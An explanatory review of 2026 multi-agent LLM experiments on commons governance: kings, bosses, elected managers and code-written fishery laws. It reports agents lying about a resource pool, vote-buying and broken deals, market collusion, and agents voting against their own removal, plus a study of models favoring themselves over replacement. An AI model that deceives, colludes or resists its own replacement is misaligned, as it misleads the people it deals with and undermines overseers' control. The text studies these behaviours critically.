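Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, looked at powerful agents that nobody can vote out. In this simulation, called SovSim, four agents running on the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Ordinary agents can take up to $30 each per round. Whatever remains then doubles, up to $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. Borah compared four versions of the game:

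- Four equal citizens choose at the same time.
- Three workers choose first, and a boss then sees their choices and takes up to $30.
- Three peasants choose first, and a king can then take everything that is left.
- A king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and they never see the true figure.

Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models. The table gives the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds.

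| Version | Average of 11 models | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.1-Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal citizens | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Boss | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| King | 27% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| King who announces the pool | 13% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Self-interest alone doesn't explain why so many kings ruined the pool. Each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains after everyone's harvest. Suppose the peasants take $12 each, which leaves $84. The king earns $22.25 if it takes $15 and lets the pool refill, or $28 if it takes all $84 and ends the game. Emptying the pool gains the king $5.75 now but loses it $22.25 in every later round, so even a purely selfish king should wait until the last round to take everything.

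Kings played by GPT-4o took about $15 a round until the last round, when they took about $75. Kings played by GPT-4o-mini took 96 percent of what was left, and every run ended after one round. Yet GPT-4o-mini had picked a sustainable amount every time in a separate test of 50 questions. Replacing the words "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made little difference to either model's behavior.

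Borah adapted the game from a laboratory experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker in which people played only once, so a human king had no later rounds to consider. Those kings took $18.16 on average, while GPT-4o-mini's kings took $72.60 in the first of 12 rounds.

When kings could announce the size of the pool, they gave a false figure in 93.9 percent of rounds across the six models Borah checked. Most understated it, which encouraged the peasants to take less. This is weak evidence of spontaneous lying, because the king's prompt allowed false announcements and included a request to explain its strategy. Compared with the ordinary king game, the false announcements didn't significantly shorten survival in these models, but they raised the king's average take from 56 to 65 percent of what was left and made payoffs less equal.

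### Elections that rarely replaced anyone

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) let an elected manager punish and reward workers in a public goods game. Each of the five agents receives 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed to the pool returns 0.32 to each of them. The manager sees what each agent contributed, while the workers see only the total. The manager can spend up to 10 of its own tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards, and each token spent takes three from the target or gives it three.

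The group elects a manager every five rounds. The incumbent defends its record, and the candidates make speeches and can send private offers to voters. The incumbent can run again and vote for itself.

In groups where all agents ran on the same model, the incumbent won all 27 elections. In mixed groups, the incumbent lost 4 of 48, and in those four elections the job passed between Claude and Grok agents. Not every agent supported the incumbents. With five votes, an incumbent that votes for itself can win with one other supporter if the remaining three agents each vote for a different candidate.

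Seyedin and colleagues interpret this as entrenched leadership, but the voters may have had little reason to replace the incumbent. In a same-model group, every challenger uses the same model as the incumbent. In the mixed groups, agents contributed something to the pool in at least 99 percent of cases, so voters had no obvious failure to punish. An experiment that installed a clearly bad manager and then held an election would be more informative.

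Candidates promised voters high contributions, rewards for cooperators and, in Claude's case, consequences for free-riders. When the job carried no salary, only Claude and Qwen agents offered private deals. Agents from three more models also did so when it paid 5 tokens a round.

| Private deal offers per 100 agent-rounds | No salary | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
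| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Some of these offers were not attempts to buy votes, as some of the published examples only propose that two agents both contribute more. The researchers also didn't check the categories against human judgment. Of the vote-for-reward deals they could trace from start to finish, both sides kept 18 percent, voters broke 39 percent, and managers broke 33 percent.

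Once in office, managers seem to have made less difference than the paper suggests. Grok agents cooperated in 16 percent of cases when they had no manager and could not communicate, and in 100 percent under a manager. But in another experiment, they cooperated in 95 percent of cases with communication alone. Qwen agents cooperated in 62 percent of cases with communication alone and in 56 to 76 percent with a manager, and they kept breaking their public promises.

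Choosing the manager by election didn't improve results either. Averaged over the six models, agents gained 295 tokens each under elected managers, 301 under permanent managers and 299 when the job rotated every round. These differences are small, and each average is based on only five runs per model.

Voters may also choose a leader for reasons unrelated to performance. Seyedin and colleagues found that telling agents which model each player ran on did not affect cooperation. But in a leader-election game in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents who knew one another's model families appealed to that shared identity. One GPT agent switched its support to another GPT candidate so that the GPT agents would present a united front.

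### Choosing the leader or limiting the office

An election protects a group only if voters recognize a self-serving candidate before it takes office. In AgentElect, the lake lasted 1.1 months on average under a permanent competitive leader, so a vote the following month would usually come too late. Elections also don't restrain the agents who lose.

A limit on what the leader can take helps the group even when it has chosen a bad leader. Borah's boss and king both move last and see everyone else's choices, but only the boss has a $30 limit. Across six models, groups with a boss lasted 8.2 rounds on average, while groups with a king lasted 4.5. In 30 matched pairs of runs, the boss's group lasted longer in 22 and the king's in one.

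The ceiling didn't make the leader less selfish. GPT-5's boss took about $30 in every round, while each worker took about $9. Together they took $57, just under the sustainable $60, so the pool lasted all 12 rounds even though the boss took more than half. GPT-5 groups with a king lasted only 3.8 rounds. A cap on the leader can therefore prevent collapse and still leave the leader with a large advantage.

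Borah wrote this ceiling into the game and the program enforced it, so no agent had to propose it or vote for it. AgentElect's leaders could announce quotas but not enforce them. A leader with the power to make binding rules could use it for the group or for itself. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, where the program carries out every law, a single ruler passed 3.27 laws per run, nearly as many as the 3.73 that groups passed by majority vote.

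## Laws written as computer code in a shared fishery

Gregory Rehm of Meta introduced GovSim-SelfGovern in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026). It gives a fishing group the binding powers that AgentElect's leaders lacked. Five agents share a lake, as in the original GovSim by Piatti and colleagues, but they can also write laws as short computer programs. The simulation carries out any law that a majority approves.

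Each agent also needs 7 units of fish to eat per round and makes up any shortfall from its savings. An agent whose savings can't cover the shortfall starves and leaves the game for good. A run lasts 12 rounds unless the fish stock collapses first. A group can fail by emptying the lake or by letting members starve.

### One round

1. Each agent chooses how many fish to catch.
2. The agents discuss the situation and possible rules in ordinary language.
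3. Each agent may propose one law as a function in Python, a common programming language. It can also propose to amend or repeal an existing law, or do nothing.
4. A checker runs each proposal on a copy of the simulated world. If the law breaks a restriction, its author sees the error and gets up to two attempts to fix it.
5. The agents vote on the proposals that passed the check, and a majority enacts a law.
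6. Each agent records a memory of the round.

Enacted laws run again at the start of every later round until the group amends or repeals them.

The ballot shows voters the law's name, its author, a one-sentence summary and a list of what the law changed in the trial run, but not the code. That list covers only immediate effects, so a law that acts only when fish run low can reach the ballot with no effects listed. A single model plays every role in a run, so it writes the laws, summarizes them for the ballot and casts all five votes.

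### What a law can change

A law can respond to changing conditions because it can read the stock, the lake's capacity, the round number and each agent's past catches, but it can change only six things.

| What a law can change | Limit |
|---|---|
| An agent's catch cap for the next round | Cap plus savings must come to at least 7 units |
| An agent's savings | All transfers must balance |
| The group's treasury | Cannot go below zero, and all transfers must balance |
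| The share of an over-the-cap catch that the program takes back | Between 0 and 1 (1 by default) |
| Whether an agent is still in the game | At least one agent must remain |
| The maximum number of agents | At least one |

Transfers balance if

change in treasury + sum of changes in agents' savings = 0

Agents can therefore tax one another and pay out welfare, but they can't vote to give themselves fish that nobody caught, change the stock directly, or reduce how much each agent needs to eat.

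If a law breaks one of these limits in its trial run, it never reaches the ballot. If an enacted law breaks one later, the program corrects the result and notifies all the agents. For example, one Mistral Small 4 group passed a law that topped up poor agents' savings but did not take the money from the treasury. The law passed its trial because no agent was poor enough at the time to trigger a payment. When an agent later did, the program reversed the payment.

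The limit on how low catch caps can go matters most when fish are scarce. If five agents have no savings, no law can cap their total catch below 35 units. When the lake can replace only 28, caps alone can't prevent a collapse.

### Why code closes the gap between a rule and its enforcement

In Gupta and colleagues' simulation, the winning policy was a sentence, and each agent decided what it meant and whether to follow it. An experimenter could instead write a program that translates such sentences into actions. As Rehm points out, that program would lose or mistranslate any proposal it wasn't built to handle, so the experimenter would be deciding which institutions the agents could have. In GovSim-SelfGovern, the agents vote on code, and the winning code itself runs. If it caps catches at 7 and an agent takes 10, the program takes back 3 by default.

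*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a blockchain system, not yet fully tested, in which agents vote on plain-language proposals and a separate "Codifier" agent turns them into executable contracts by filling in templates. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which a separate language-model legislature makes the laws, and the company and three workers who live under them can sue but not vote.

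Other experiments suggest that agents treat enforced rules differently from rules that are only written down. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had pairs of model-run firms repeatedly choose how much of two products to make. Without any rule, half of the 90 runs ended in severe collusion, with the firms dividing the market between them. A written ban in the firms' prompts did not reliably reduce collusion. When a program watched the market data and imposed warnings, fines and suspensions, the share of runs with severe collusion fell to 5.6 percent. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents negotiated contracts written in ordinary language, then broke them when that was convenient.

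The form of a rule can affect outcomes even when a program enforces it either way. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents crossed a board on which each needed colored chips that the other held. The agents could first agree on who would supply the chips for which squares. Both agents reached the goal in 79 percent of games when software turned the agreement into structured data, but in 46 percent when a judge model read the negotiation and applied the agreement. Without any contract, both reached it in 61 percent.

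The contracts covered about the same number of squares in both cases, and the game carried out the payments automatically. But agents with ordinary-language contracts made fewer of the extra trades they still needed, often citing the contract as a reason not to trade. Code may therefore help partly because agents can see how much they have agreed.

### Three lakes

GovSim-SelfGovern uses the original game's doubling rule but lets the lake's capacity change:

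next stock = min(C, 2 × max(0, S − H))

Here *S* is the stock before the harvest, *H* is the group's total catch, and *C* is the lake's capacity in the next round. As in the original game, catching half of a full lake is sustainable if the capacity is stable.

| Setting | Capacity | Sustainable catch per round once capacity is stable | Five agents need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 throughout | 50 | 35 |
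| Duress | Falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls from 100 to 56 | 28 | 35 |

In the two harder settings, capacity falls by up to 15 units a round. Half the capacity under duress is 50, 42.5 and 35 units in the first three rounds and 32.5 in each of the remaining nine. A group that takes these amounts can save 22.5 units early on. It then falls short by 2.5 units a round for nine rounds, which also adds up to 22.5. Everyone can survive, but only if the group starts saving before it has a problem. (A group with perfect foresight could do a little better by catching fish that the shrinking lake was about to lose.)

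Under fatal scarcity, five agents later fall short by 7 units a round, which is what one agent eats. Four agents need 28 units a round and can live on the lake indefinitely. Over nine rounds, the shortfall for five is 63 units, and the early surplus covers only 22.5 of it. The group needs savings from outside the lake, or it has to shrink.

Restraint won't solve this. If five agents without savings each take only the 7 units they need, a full lake of 56 drops to 42 after one round and 14 after two, which is too little to feed all five in the third.

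### Survival with and without laws

Rehm tested eight models, all smaller or mid-tier by 2026 standards. Each model ran five times per setting with lawmaking and five times without. Groups without lawmaking could still talk. The main measure, intact survival, requires the run to reach round 12 with no agent starving. A looser measure requires only that at least one agent remain at the end. Each row of the table covers 40 runs.

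| Setting | Lawmaking | Intact survival | At least one agent left | Average rounds completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | No | 52.5% | 72.5% | 9.97 |
| Abundance | Yes | 75.0% | 85.0% | 11.05 |
| Duress | No | 5.0% | 20.0% | 7.40 |
| Duress | Yes | 5.0% | 22.5% | 8.57 |
| Fatal scarcity | No | 0.0% | 20.0% | 7.47 |
| Fatal scarcity | Yes | 2.5% | 25.0% | 8.10 |

Self-government seems to help when there is enough fish for everyone, but the evidence is weaker than the jump from 52.5 to 75 percent suggests. Each run with lawmaking was paired with a run without it that used the same model and random seed. Both runs had the same outcome in 25 of the 40 pairs. Lawmaking groups did better in 12 of the other 15 pairs and worse in 3. A split at least that lopsided would happen by chance about 3.5 percent of the time (p = .035). But this was one of six such comparisons, and each additional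 comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look impressive by luck. After a standard correction for this, p rises to .211, well short of significance.

Some models also accounted for much more of the gain than others. The last column gives the number of laws each model's groups passed across all three settings, calculated from the published passage rates.

| Model | Intact runs under abundance, no lawmaking | With lawmaking | Laws passed, all settings |
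|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 101 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 93 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 51 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 70 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 67 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 69 |

Haiku 4.5 improved the most with lawmaking. Without laws, its groups overfished in every round and lasted 2.6 rounds on average. GPT-5.4 Nano's groups also did slightly better with lawmaking, succeeding in one more run out of five, but they never passed a law. A difference that small doesn't mean much. It may be luck, or it may come from the extra step of thinking about rules.

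Mistral Large 3 had the opposite problem from Haiku. Under abundance and without lawmaking, its groups never took more than the lake could replace, but agents starved in all five runs because they caught too little. Lawmaking didn't fix this. Laws in this simulation can cap an agent's catch but can't order an agent to fish more.

The failure in Duress is more revealing, since everyone could have survived. With lawmaking, only 2 of 40 groups kept every member alive, the same number as without it. Both successes without lawmaking were Qwen 3.5 Flash groups. Lawmaking extended runs by about one round on average, so some laws probably slowed the decline, but they rarely produced the early saving that groups needed.

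Across the three settings, the agents made 2,171 valid proposals and passed 531 of them. Nearly half of the proposals were catch caps, and 35 percent of those passed. Another 30 percent were welfare measures, and 23 percent of those passed. Most of the rest would have removed members, and the agents almost always voted those down. Most proposals therefore aimed to conserve fish or support poor members, although these categories don't show whether a particular law favored its author.

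### A law that left one agent

Only one of the 40 lawmaking groups in this comparison survived fatal scarcity. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and survived by passing a law, `emergency_population_cap`, that removed four of its five members, including the agent that wrote the law.

| Code | What it does |
|---|---|
| `sustainable_threshold = world.capacity / 2` | Sets a threshold at half the lake's capacity, which is 28 for a lake of 56. |
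| `if world.stock < sustainable_threshold:` | Runs the rest of the law only if fewer than 28 units of fish are left. |
| `available_for_catch = max(0, world.stock - sustainable_threshold * 0.5)` | Sets aside 14 units and counts the rest as available to catch. |
| `sustainable_agents = max(1, int(available_for_catch / world.poverty_line))` | Divides the available fish by the 7 units each agent needs and rounds down, but never below one agent. |
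| `active_agents = [a for a in world.agents if a.active]` | Lists the agents still in the game. |
| `if len(active_agents) > sustainable_agents:` | Continues only if there are more agents than the fish can support. |
| `active_agents.sort(key=lambda a: a.rounds_active)` | Sorts the agents by time in the game, newest first. |
| `for i, agent in enumerate(active_agents):` | Goes down the sorted list, numbering the agents from zero. |
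| `if i >= sustainable_agents:` | Picks out everyone beyond the number that can stay. |
| `agent.active = False` | Removes them from the game. |
| `return world` | Hands the changed world back to the simulation. |

On a lake of 56, the law always keeps exactly one agent, although its calculation seems to adjust the size of the group to the amount of fish. The law applies only when the stock is below 28, so subtracting 14 leaves less than 14 units, which is never enough for two agents.

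One agent is the right number for a lake so depleted, because a stock below 28 can sustain only a catch of less than 14. But a full lake of 56 would have supported four agents, so the group could have removed one member instead of four if it had acted while the lake was full.

The author's comments in the code describe the cap as temporary and mention a "fair lottery", but the code contains no random draw and no step that brings anyone back. Sorting by time in the game wouldn't have separated the agents either, because all five had started together. Python leaves tied items in their existing order, so whoever was first on the list stayed.

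An executable law does what its code specifies, which may differ from what its author meant or wrote in the comments. The trial run reveals some of these differences by listing the law's actual effects. In this case, the ballot named the four agents who would go, and the law passed by three votes to two.

### What "intact" counts

This run scored as intact because nobody starved, although only one of the five agents was left. Rehm openly defines the measure as survival without uncontrolled starvation and counts deliberate removals separately. The definition usefully separates a decision from an accident, but a reader who sees that a community survived intact will probably assume that all five agents remained.

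The looser measure has a similar weakness, since a group passes it even if four agents starved. The number of agents left at the end of the runs that reached round 12 is more informative. The published averages imply that these runs ended with a mean of 4.7 of the original five agents under abundance with lawmaking, but only 1.8 under fatal scarcity.

### Three changes under fatal scarcity

Rehm then changed one feature at a time in the harshest setting to see what was limiting the groups. One change gave the agents more time to reason, another gave the group some savings, and the third removed the vote. Each version again had 40 runs. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages and counts.

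| Version | Intact survival | At least one agent left | Agents left in runs that reached round 12 | Laws passed per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 25.0% | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Majority vote with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 37.5% | 2.2 | 10.6 |
| Majority vote with a starting treasury | 27.5% | 32.5% | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Single ruler | 15.0% | 27.5% | 1.7 | 3.3 |

With extended reasoning, the models worked through the problem at length before proposing laws or making decisions. They passed 62 percent of proposals, compared with 24 percent in the standard version. They also proposed and passed more laws that could remove members, and all eleven intact runs involved removals. Not every model benefited, as Qwen 3.5 Flash groups lasted an average of only 2.8 rounds with extended reasoning, compared with 10.4 without it.

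The starting treasury held 100 units, more than enough to cover the later shortfall of 63. All the agents could see it, but the money stayed there unless they passed a law to distribute it. None of the nine groups that never passed a law survived intact. Of the eleven groups that survived intact, ten still had all five members. The treasury therefore produced the same headline result as extended reasoning, but the agents fared far better.

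That success was concentrated in three models. Qwen 3.5 Flash groups survived intact in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 groups did so in three runs each. The other five models had no intact runs, even with enough savings to feed everyone and the power to spend them. GPT-5.4 Nano's groups proposed no valid laws. GPT-5.4 Mini's groups passed about 30, but all their runs still ended after seven rounds.

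In the last version, one agent, the ruler, could enact any valid law without a vote, and every proposal to remove members became law. The checker rejected any law that would remove the ruler, so the ruler could shrink the group without risking its own removal. Qwen 3.5 122B's groups counted as surviving intact in four of five runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5's in two, while the other six models had no intact runs. Qwen's groups had nevertheless lost most of their members, finishing with 1.8 agents on average.

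The improvements for reasoning (p = .006) and the treasury (p = .002) were statistically significant, but the improvement from 2.5 to 15 percent was not (p = .062). None of these p-values is corrected for multiple tests.

The ruler's result is also hard to interpret because replacing the vote with a ruler changed who drafted laws and how many they proposed. Groups that voted produced about 16 valid proposals per run, while groups under a ruler produced only 3.3, so the voting groups still passed slightly more laws. A ruler might have done better than a majority with the same number of proposals, or the group may have lost something when most members stopped drafting laws. Rehm suggests testing a ruler that uses extended reasoning, which might raise the number of laws without bringing back the vote.

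## Votes on removing a member of the fishery

On a lake that can feed only four agents, removing one member early would let the others survive. In the main comparison of *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, groups in GovSim-SelfGovern proposed 464 laws that could exile a member, about one in five of all proposals, and passed 13 of them.

The ballot's preview shows voters only a law's immediate effects. If a law would remove Kate at once, the preview names her. It leaves out any removal that waits for a condition not yet met, which Rehm calls a deferred removal.

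Exile laws whose preview named a victim made up 16.9 percent of the 2,171 proposals. They passed only 1.6 percent of the time, the lowest rate for any type of law. Deferred exile laws made up 4.5 percent of proposals and passed 7.1 percent of the time.

| Setting | All proposals | Exile with a named victim: passed / proposed | Deferred exile: passed / proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 852 | 2 / 91 | 1 / 26 |
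| Duress | 688 | 2 / 157 | 3 / 43 |
| Fatal scarcity | 631 | 2 / 118 | 3 / 29 |
| Fatal scarcity, extended reasoning | 685 | 12 / 93 | 35 / 63 |
| Fatal scarcity, starting treasury | 824 | 0 / 15 | 5 / 34 |

Agents proposed exile most often under duress, where good planning could have kept everyone alive, rather than in hopeless situations. Even under abundance, exile made up 14 percent of proposals. A starting treasury cut the share to 6 percent.

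Exile may also have come too late to help. All seven groups that removed someone within the first three rounds survived without starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until the seventh round or later. These counts are small, though, and groups that can agree on a law early may have been more likely to survive anyway.

### Who voted no

Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 bills that named specific agents for removal targeted at least two, often including the agent that proposed the bill. Only one of the 91 passed, and it left a single agent on the lake.

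Self-interest is an obvious explanation for the no votes. Of the 701 exile laws across every version of the game, 689 have no agent's name in their code. For example, one law by a Qwen 3.5 Flash agent divides the stock by 7, the number of fish each agent needs, and removes every agent whose place in the list is past the result. An author might therefore not learn until the trial run that its own law would remove it.

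Agents were much less likely to vote for their own bills when the preview named the bill's author. In the fatal-scarcity votes without extended reasoning, they voted yes 66 percent of the time when the preview named only others and 19 percent when it named them. Support dropped in seven of the eight models. Qwen 3.5 122B agents approved their own bills 85 percent of the time when the preview named a peer and 3 percent when it named the author.

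This comparison is confounded by the number of agents removed, because a law that removes four agents is more likely to remove its author than a law that removes one. Some authors may have been rejecting the number of removals rather than their own removal. Self-protection also can't explain the votes of the agents who would have stayed. The lake can't feed five, so a selfish agent should favor removing someone else, yet these agents approved the bills only 18 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent among the agents facing removal.

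The models may vote against exile because they prefer to do nothing. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) gave eight models moral dilemmas in two versions with opposite defaults. In one version, a friend will put down an injured deer only if asked. In the other, the friend will do it unless stopped. A model that answers no both times chooses inaction regardless of what happens to the deer. The models did this in 6 to 55 percent of the dilemmas. A vote against exile is also a vote for inaction, even if the group then starves. Rehm's ballots can't rule out this explanation because removal always required a yes vote. A reversed ballot, on which a member is removed unless the group votes to prevent it, would help test it.

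Some models may also tend to answer "no" whatever the question. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which both voted in the fishery, leaned strongly toward "no" on both questions. This bias could lower support for every law, but it wouldn't explain why a model's answer changes between two ballots in the same format.

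Discussion before the vote probably wasn't the obstacle to removing a member. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* that after talking in pairs or threes, six models became more accepting of directly harming one person to benefit others. But the harm in those dilemmas always fell on someone outside the discussion, while an agent in the fishery could be voting on its own removal.

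Human groups will vote to expel members when expulsion serves as a punishment. In Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman's *Cooperation Under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment* (2004), groups expelled only their lowest contributors, and contributions rose to nearly 100 percent. The choice is harder when there isn't enough for everyone to survive, because the group may have to expel someone even if nobody has done anything wrong.

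### One law on 5,760 ballots

To test self-interest properly, Rehm kept one law fixed and changed only whom it removed. Each vote took place outside the game, as a single question to a model with no prior history. The model voted as an agent called Alex on a law that would permanently remove either Alex or another agent, Blair. The ballot described abundance, duress or fatal scarcity, and included either no extra text or one of eleven notes. Four of these notes each combined two shorter ones.

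8 models × 2 reasoning modes × 3 levels of scarcity × 2 victims × 12 note conditions × 5 repeats = 5,760 ballots

The ballot also included precalculated totals for the voter. Under fatal scarcity, these showed that the lake could provide at most 364 fish over the whole run, while five agents needed 420 and four needed 336.

Without a note, agents approved their own removal 4 percent of the time under abundance, 8 percent under duress and 34 percent under fatal scarcity. Averaged over the three levels, they approved Blair's removal 50 percent of the time and their own 15 percent. Since only the name changed, this difference is much better evidence of self-protection than the authors' votes in the game.

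It also suggests that reluctance to harm a peer wasn't why most exile bills failed. The published counts imply that, under fatal scarcity and without a note, seven of the models approved Blair's removal on 60 of 70 ballots, or 86 percent. The counts exclude the eighth model, Mistral Large 3, because it couldn't run with extended reasoning. In the live game, agents who would have stayed under an exile bill voted for it only 18 percent of the time. But the live bills usually removed more agents, and voters had to work out for themselves whether the lake could feed everyone. Either difference could account for much of the gap.

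The table shows how the main notes changed approval. The first two columns of figures average over all three levels of scarcity.

| Note added to the ballot | Removing a peer | Removing oneself | Removing oneself under fatal scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% | 33.8% |
| The rules permit removal | 49.2% | 16.7% | 41.2% |
| Too much demand will collapse the lake | 56.2% | 20.8% | 47.5% |
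| The removed agent leaves safely | 51.2% | 21.2% | 42.5% |
| The removed agent will not survive | 39.6% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| Removal requires due process | 22.5% | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| Duty to the community | 56.2% | 51.2% | 91.2% |
| Own survival comes first | 62.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Duty to the community, and the removed agent will not survive | 50.4% | 31.7% | 73.8% |

Rehm describes the most striking result, the swing from 2.5 to 91 percent, as the effect of a single sentence, but both notes are short paragraphs that come close to telling the agent how to vote. The duty note praises willingness to make hard sacrifices and promises that communal survival will reward them. The self-interest note urges the agent to be skeptical of proposals to remove it and ranks the agent's own survival above any collective claim. The swing therefore partly measures how well models follow instructions, and Rehm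 treats the duty note's effect as an upper bound on the effect of framing.

The agents didn't follow the duty note blindly, though, since it barely changed their votes under abundance, where removing someone would save nobody. The note raised support for removing a peer by only 6 points, even though it included an explicit endorsement of such removals. But most agents already approved them under fatal scarcity, so support had little room to rise.

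The due-process note cut support for removing a peer by 28 points, while the note that the victim would die cut it by 10. The due-process note allowed removal only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. The law on the ballot met none of these conditions, so a voter who followed the note had to vote no. The note about death didn't forbid removal, so the difference doesn't show that these models care more about procedure than about a peer's life.

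Even so, harm to the removed agent had a surprisingly weak effect on votes. The note about death lowered support for removing a peer by more than 10 points in only three of the eight models. A note that the removed agent would leave peacefully and take up another profession raised support by 1 point. Voters reported an ethical concern on more than 90 percent of ballots under every note, but they were answering a direct question about whether they saw any moral cost, so their answers are weak evidence of how much weight they gave it.

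Extended reasoning made agents more willing to remove someone when the removal would help. Across 1,800 matched pairs of ballots from five models, reasoning changed 252 votes from no to yes and 124 from yes to no. The shift was strongest when the law would remove the voter itself, with 155 changes to yes and 44 to no. When resources were abundant, reasoning slightly lowered approval.

Under fatal scarcity, extended reasoning raised yes votes from 34 to 53 of 70 without a note but lowered them from 30 to 18 with the due-process note, across the seven models that could reason at length. Reasoning seems to have made the models' votes depend more on the circumstances described on the ballot, including the rules.

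### The same removal, now or later

Deferred exile laws also passed more often in the live game. Across the three versions of fatal scarcity with voting, groups passed 34 percent of deferred exile laws, compared with 6 percent of exile laws with a named victim. The two kinds of law also differed in other ways, so Rehm edited one law from a Mistral Small 4 game to isolate the effect of deferral.

The law takes effect when the fish stock falls to a set threshold. It limits each agent's catch to the minimum that agent needs, then removes any agent whose last catch plus savings comes to less than 7 fish. On every ballot, one agent had caught 5 fish and the others 7. When the threshold was just above the current stock, the law removed the agent with 5 fish immediately, and the preview named that agent. When the threshold was 10, the law had no immediate effect, so the ballot listed none.

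Each version had a harmless counterpart that changed the selected agent's catch cap instead of removing the agent. A fifth version also deferred the removal but added a true statement naming the agent to be removed. The eight models returned 2,382 usable ballots, all without extended reasoning.

| Version of the law | All ballots | Selected agent is a peer | Selected agent is the voter |
|---|---|---|---|
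| Immediate removal, victim named | 8.3% | 13.6% | 3.0% |
| Immediate harmless law | 60.1% | 61.2% | 59.0% |
| Deferred removal | 54.7% | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| Deferred harmless law | 63.0% | 64.4% | 61.7% |
| Deferred removal, future victim named | 32.6% | 51.3% | 13.9% |

When removal was immediate, a law removing an agent received 52 points less support than a law protecting it. When removal was deferred, the gap was only 8 points. Deferral raised approval in seven of the eight models. Haiku 4.5 approved immediate removal on 0 of 60 ballots and deferred removal on all 60, while GPT-5.4 Nano rejected almost everything in both cases. The votes on harmless laws also show that voters weren't simply rejecting every proposal.

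Several results suggest that voters realized the deferred law would remove agents. The one-sentence summary on the ballot stated that the law would deactivate agents. Two-thirds of the voters who saw it mentioned the removal when explaining their vote on the deferred law, compared with 2.7 percent for the harmless twin. With Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B, every voter who mentioned the removal still voted yes.

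Half the ballots showed the law's full code, including the line that removes an agent, instead of the summary. On these ballots, 80 percent of voters mentioned the deferred removal. Showing the code lowered approval of the deferred removal from 74 to 35 percent and of the deferred harmless law from 81 to 45 percent, so the gap between them changed little, from 7 to 10 points.

A follow-up separated the effect of timing from the effect of naming who would be removed. Rehm added an immediate removal whose preview gave the number of agents to be removed but did not identify them. This run produced 1,913 usable ballots.

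| | Peer removed now | Peer removed later | Voter removed now | Voter removed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot doesn't name the victim | 16.0% | 56.1% | 14.0% | 53.8% |
| Ballot names the victim | 14.8% | 50.6% | 3.8% | 15.3% |

When the proposal was to remove a peer, differences in support came almost entirely from the timing of the removal. When it was to remove the voter, naming the target also had a large effect, cutting support for deferred removal by 39 points. Naming a peer had a small effect on average, but the models differed. It lowered support for deferred removal by 20 to 33 points in three models and raised it by 33 points in Mistral Small 4.

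However, deferring a removal changes more than its timing. A removal that waits for the stock to fall to 10 may never happen, and if it does, the group will be in a real emergency. In the live games, groups enacted 66 deferred exile laws, and someone was later removed in only 24 of those cases, compared with 28 of 31 for laws that named a victim. A voter could reasonably prefer the deferred version because it is less likely to hurt anyone and is better justified when it does. Scheduling a removal that is certain to happen two rounds later would test the effect of delay alone.

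Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Future lock-in*, found that people were more likely to choose what they felt they should do over what they wanted to do when the choice would take effect in the distant future. Voters may have seen exile as something they should do but didn't want to do, though the fishery experiment doesn't test that.

### Stable preferences or responses to the ballot

Rehm concludes that the agents have almost no stable disposition toward sacrifice. The same conclusion about self-protection would be too strong, because on average the agents protected themselves whenever a ballot identified the voter as the victim.

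It disappeared when the ballot did not name the member to be removed. A careful voter could still have seen which agent was short of fish at the time of the vote, but a law that takes effect later might remove a different agent. Even a selfish agent can support a law that will probably remove another member.

The strength of this self-protection varies a lot with the setting. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace its AI system with a better one. Each model answered once as the current system and once as the replacement. Sonnet 4.5 favored itself in both roles 3.5 percent of the time, the lowest rate of the 23. But it never accepted its own removal on Rehm's fixed ballots without a note. In the live fishery, three of the four Sonnet agents named in the emergency population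 law voted for that law.

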